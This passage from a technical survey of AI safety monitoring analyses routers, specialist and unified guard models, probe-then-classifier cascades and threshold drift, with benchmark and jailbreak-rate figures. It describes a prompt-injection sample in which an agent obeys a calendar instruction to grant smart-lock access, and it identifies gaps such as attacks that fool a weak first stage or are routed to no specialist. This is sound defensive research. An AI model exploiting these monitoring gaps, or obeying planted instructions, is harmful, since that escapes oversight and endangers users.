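The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, which probably explains the result. The researchers chose the weights using the test set, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights worked almost as well.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* makes a related point about panels of language models acting as judges: *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that correlated errors limit how much independent evidence a panel can provide, however large it is. If the errors of every pair of *n* detectors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is the same as for

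*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent detectors. With a correlation of 0.3, 15 detectors are worth 2.9 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. With a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand are worth less than two.

### When does a router pay off?

A router avoids most of the extra false alarms because only one specialist judges each case. But it can choose the wrong one. Suppose the right specialist catches 80% of bad cases, a wrong one catches 30%, and a general monitor catches 60%, all at the same false positive rate. If the router is right a share *a* of the time, the routed system's recall is

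0.80*a* + 0.30(1 − *a*) = 0.30 + 0.50*a*.

This is higher than the general monitor's recall of 0.60 only if the router is right more than 60% of the time. Some routers can also fail to send a case to any specialist. If every mistake were like this, recall on misrouted cases would be zero, and the router would have to be right more than 75% of the time to beat the general monitor.

Some misbehavior belongs to no known type, so no specialist is the right one for it. If these cases make up a share *u* of all bad cases and every specialist catches 30% of them, the routed system's recall is 0.30 + 0.50*a*(1 − *u*), where *a* is now the router's accuracy on known types only. The table shows how high *a* must be to match the general monitor. The last column is for a general monitor that also does worse on unknown types.

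| Share of unknown types | Monitor catches 60% of unknown types | Monitor catches 45% of unknown types |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 67% | 63% |
| 20% | 75% | 68% |
| 40% | 100% | 80% |

A team could send unfamiliar cases to a general monitor instead. If the router recognized all of them, it would again need to be right only 60% of the time on the rest, but the team would have to maintain both the general monitor and the specialists.

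The matched deception probes described earlier correspond to a router that never makes a mistake.

### A router for nine merged datasets

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built and tested such a router. They first merged nine public datasets, including Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and collections of agent traces, into a benchmark called GuardZoo. They reduced the datasets' categories to 15 and had three language models relabel all 32,460 samples. The models agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 62% of the samples, and human annotators decided the rest. The shared labels give both designs a consistent definition of harm to learn, although most of them come from models.

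More than a third of the unsafe samples belong to several categories. In one example, a user asks an agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains an instruction to give someone permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent follows it. This sample is labeled as agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behavior, so a router that could choose only one specialized detector would miss part of the problem.

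RouteGuard has five specialist guard models, each with 0.6 billion parameters, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router, another fine-tuned guard model, reads the conversation and lists the domains to check. Each specialist on the list names the violations it finds, and the system combines their answers. If the list is empty, the system treats the conversation as safe without running any specialist.

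Mo and colleagues kept two of the nine datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data, out of training as unseen sources. The table compares RouteGuard with single guard models that they fine-tuned on the same data. "Unsafe F1" measures the safe/unsafe decision, and "category F1" is the average F1 over the 15 categories on unsafe samples.

| System | Unsafe F1, familiar sources | Category F1, familiar sources | Unsafe F1, unseen sources | Category F1, unseen sources |
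|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 28.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 69.7 | 65.6 | 24.5 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 91.5 | 71.0 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| Same specialists, graph-based router | 82.2 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 23.8 |

On familiar sources, RouteGuard beats the best single model by less than half a point. On unseen sources, it beats Qwen3Guard, the model family it uses for its components, by 29 points on the safe/unsafe decision. But Llama Guard trails RouteGuard by only 0.2 points on that test, so a team could get nearly all of the gain by choosing a different single model. RouteGuard's advantage is clearer in identifying the kind of harm. It scored 53.0 on unseen sources, against 46.4 for Llama Guard, when Mo and colleagues pooled all category decisions instead of averaging by category.

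The specialists are often better than the whole system's small lead suggests. On agent safety, the small specialist had an F1 of 94.4, compared with 83.1 for a single guard model 13 times its size. Specialists were also ahead on cybersecurity and slightly ahead on physical harm, but behind on the other two domains. The unseen sources contain chat and moderation text rather than agent traces, so they don't test whether the large advantage on agent safety would hold on new agent traces.

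Router quality matters a lot. Mo and colleagues tried four simpler routers with the same five specialists, and category F1 on familiar sources fell to between 48.6 and 59.0, lower than any individual guard model they fine-tuned. They also replaced the specialists with five guard models that were trained on all categories and differed only in random seed. This version did about as well as RouteGuard with a small router, and the specialists had a clear advantage only with a larger one.

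RouteGuard also still needs a general monitor: its router, which has to detect every kind of harm well enough to send it to a specialist. If the router wrongly outputs an empty list, the specialists can't correct the mistake.

A router may make it easier to add new kinds of harm. Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one at a time. At each step, they trained a new specialist for RouteGuard, left the old ones unchanged and updated the router on a 20% sample from all the domains. Single guard models that they fine-tuned on each new domain in turn got worse at naming categories. But the router was updated with examples from the old domains, so part of its advantage may come from the data rather than the design. A fairer test would give the single models the same sample.

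### One network for every category or format

A team can train one network with a separate output and threshold for each category, rather than one model per category. This saves computation because the network processes each case only once. A set of probes on the same activations works the same way, with the monitored model as the shared network. But flagging a case when any of 15 outputs crosses its threshold creates the same false alarm problem as running 15 detectors.

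Mo and colleagues argue that different threats interfere with one another when a single model learns them all. The results on agent safety fit this argument, but pooled training on 36 hate speech datasets matched or beat the specialists on most tasks. Whether interference occurs may depend on how different the tasks are.

Pham and colleagues trained a single model, UniGuard, to represent the same case similarly in every format while keeping different cases distinct. The table shows its F1 on three benchmarks with formats or policies absent from its training data. ATBench contains agent traces, and the other two supply their own policies.

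| Detector | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, UniGuard's base model | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG, for agent traces | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, for policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard, for custom policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

UniGuard has a higher average F1 score than any specialist (68.7, compared with 65.9 for AgentDoG), but on each benchmark a specialist beats it. Choosing the best specialist for each benchmark would give an average of 78.1, and choosing one of the other two at random would give 54.2. If F1 scores averaged the way recall does, which is only roughly true, a router that picks a specialist for each input would have to be right about 61% of the time to beat UniGuard. That should be easy when formats differ as much as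 an agent trace and a chat message. GPT-5.2 averaged 75.1 without a router or any training on these tasks.

UniGuard's F1 on ATBench is 57 points higher than the base model's, but this is less impressive than it looks because flagging every trace would also score about 66. F1 alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from distinguishing safe traces from unsafe ones and how much comes from flagging more traces.

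The training seems to improve UniGuard's confidence scores. Pham and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Penalizing overconfidence during training reduced this error from about 30 points to 8, with almost no change in F1. Reliable confidence scores are useful in systems that pass uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. On ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard lost only 0.35 points of F1 on average.

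### A cheap detector first

In a two-stage system, a cheap detector screens everything and a more expensive one judges only what the first passes on. The average cost of a harmless case is

cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage,

where *f* is the share of harmless cases that the first stage passes on. In Anthropic's 2025 study of cheap detectors, Cunningham and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that a probe costs 0.1% as much to run as the model it monitors. If the probe passes on 5% of harmless cases to a second detector as large as that model, the total is 5.1% of the cost of checking everything with the large detector.

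If the second stage has to confirm every alarm from the first, this design reduces false alarms rather than adding the two stages' false alarms together. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of good cases and 95% of bad ones, and the second flags 1% of the good cases it receives and 90% of the bad ones. Together they flag 0.05% of good cases and 85.5% of bad ones. But the second stage can't catch the 5% of bad cases that the first missed. If the first stage is a specialist, it may also discard unfamiliar misbehavior before it reaches a general monitor.

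In the 2025 tests, two-stage systems cut costs by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. Some did slightly better than the large detector alone, probably because the first stage filtered out some cases that the large detector would have wrongly flagged. However, nobody had attacked these detectors directly, and an attack that fools the weak first stage never reaches the large detector.

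Anthropic then tested later versions against people trying to break them. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on a sample of user conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The table compares four systems for the same weapons threats, using results from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

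| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the average of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system's probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic over a month. The system cost about one-fortieth as much as the single classifier in the second row. Most of its saving over the third system came from the first stage, which had accounted for about 77% of the third system's cost.

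The cost reduction is much clearer than the improvement in safety. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the last system and five in 569,000 on the one before it. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 serious jailbreaks, so the difference could easily be chance. The last system also refused slightly more real traffic than the two before it, although all three refusal rates are very low.

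Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini use a different two-stage rule. The probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to a prompted model. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes and the prompted model separately on several kinds of cyberattack request and harmless prompt. The table compares a simple linear probe, the improved probe they selected, and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

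| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

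Neither the selected probe nor Flash is better on every kind of input, so combining them can help. Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either one alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But the researchers compared the settings on the test data and the error bars were wide, so the exact gain is uncertain.

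Kramár and colleagues found that one type of probe, when trained only on shorter prompts, missed 87.9% of attacks in very long ones. Adding long prompts to its training data cut this to 1.3%, but training then took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score, so it missed only 3.0% without training on long prompts. They conclude that broad coverage requires both a suitable design and varied training data. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

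### When ordinary traffic changes

All of these combinations depend on thresholds, and a threshold that keeps false alarms low on one set of harmless prompts may not do so on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this with four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals and one that uses perplexity. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model.

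The researchers then set the thresholds again using real users' prompts. This brought false alarms back to around 5% but lowered recall. The table shows the results for a linear probe, with recall averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak.

| Language model | ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
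| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe had trained on other Dolly prompts, so it gave new ones especially low scores, which made the threshold too low for real traffic. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts.

A small change in a detector's threshold can determine whether it catches few or all attacks of one kind. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for attacks that add a specially chosen ending to a harmful request. It caught 11.4% of these attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of the attacks when it flagged 7.6%. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%, none of the detectors that use internal signals averaged more than 42% recall on any model.

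Adjusting a detector to catch one kind of attack can make it worse at catching others. The detector MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of harmless and malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with ones resembling an attack it had missed. On Llama-3, recall on that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other 11 attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the change lowered recall on the targeted attack from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding a separate detector for the new attack would leave the old one's scores unchanged, but the new detector would need its own share of the false alarm budget.

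Setting these thresholds for 15 detectors takes a lot of data. If each detector has a false positive rate of 0.067%, a sample of 15,000 harmless cases would produce only about ten false alarms per detector, enough to estimate each threshold roughly. If a change in traffic then tripled every detector's false positive rate, the combined rate would rise from 1% to about 3%, and the team would need a new sample to reset the thresholds.
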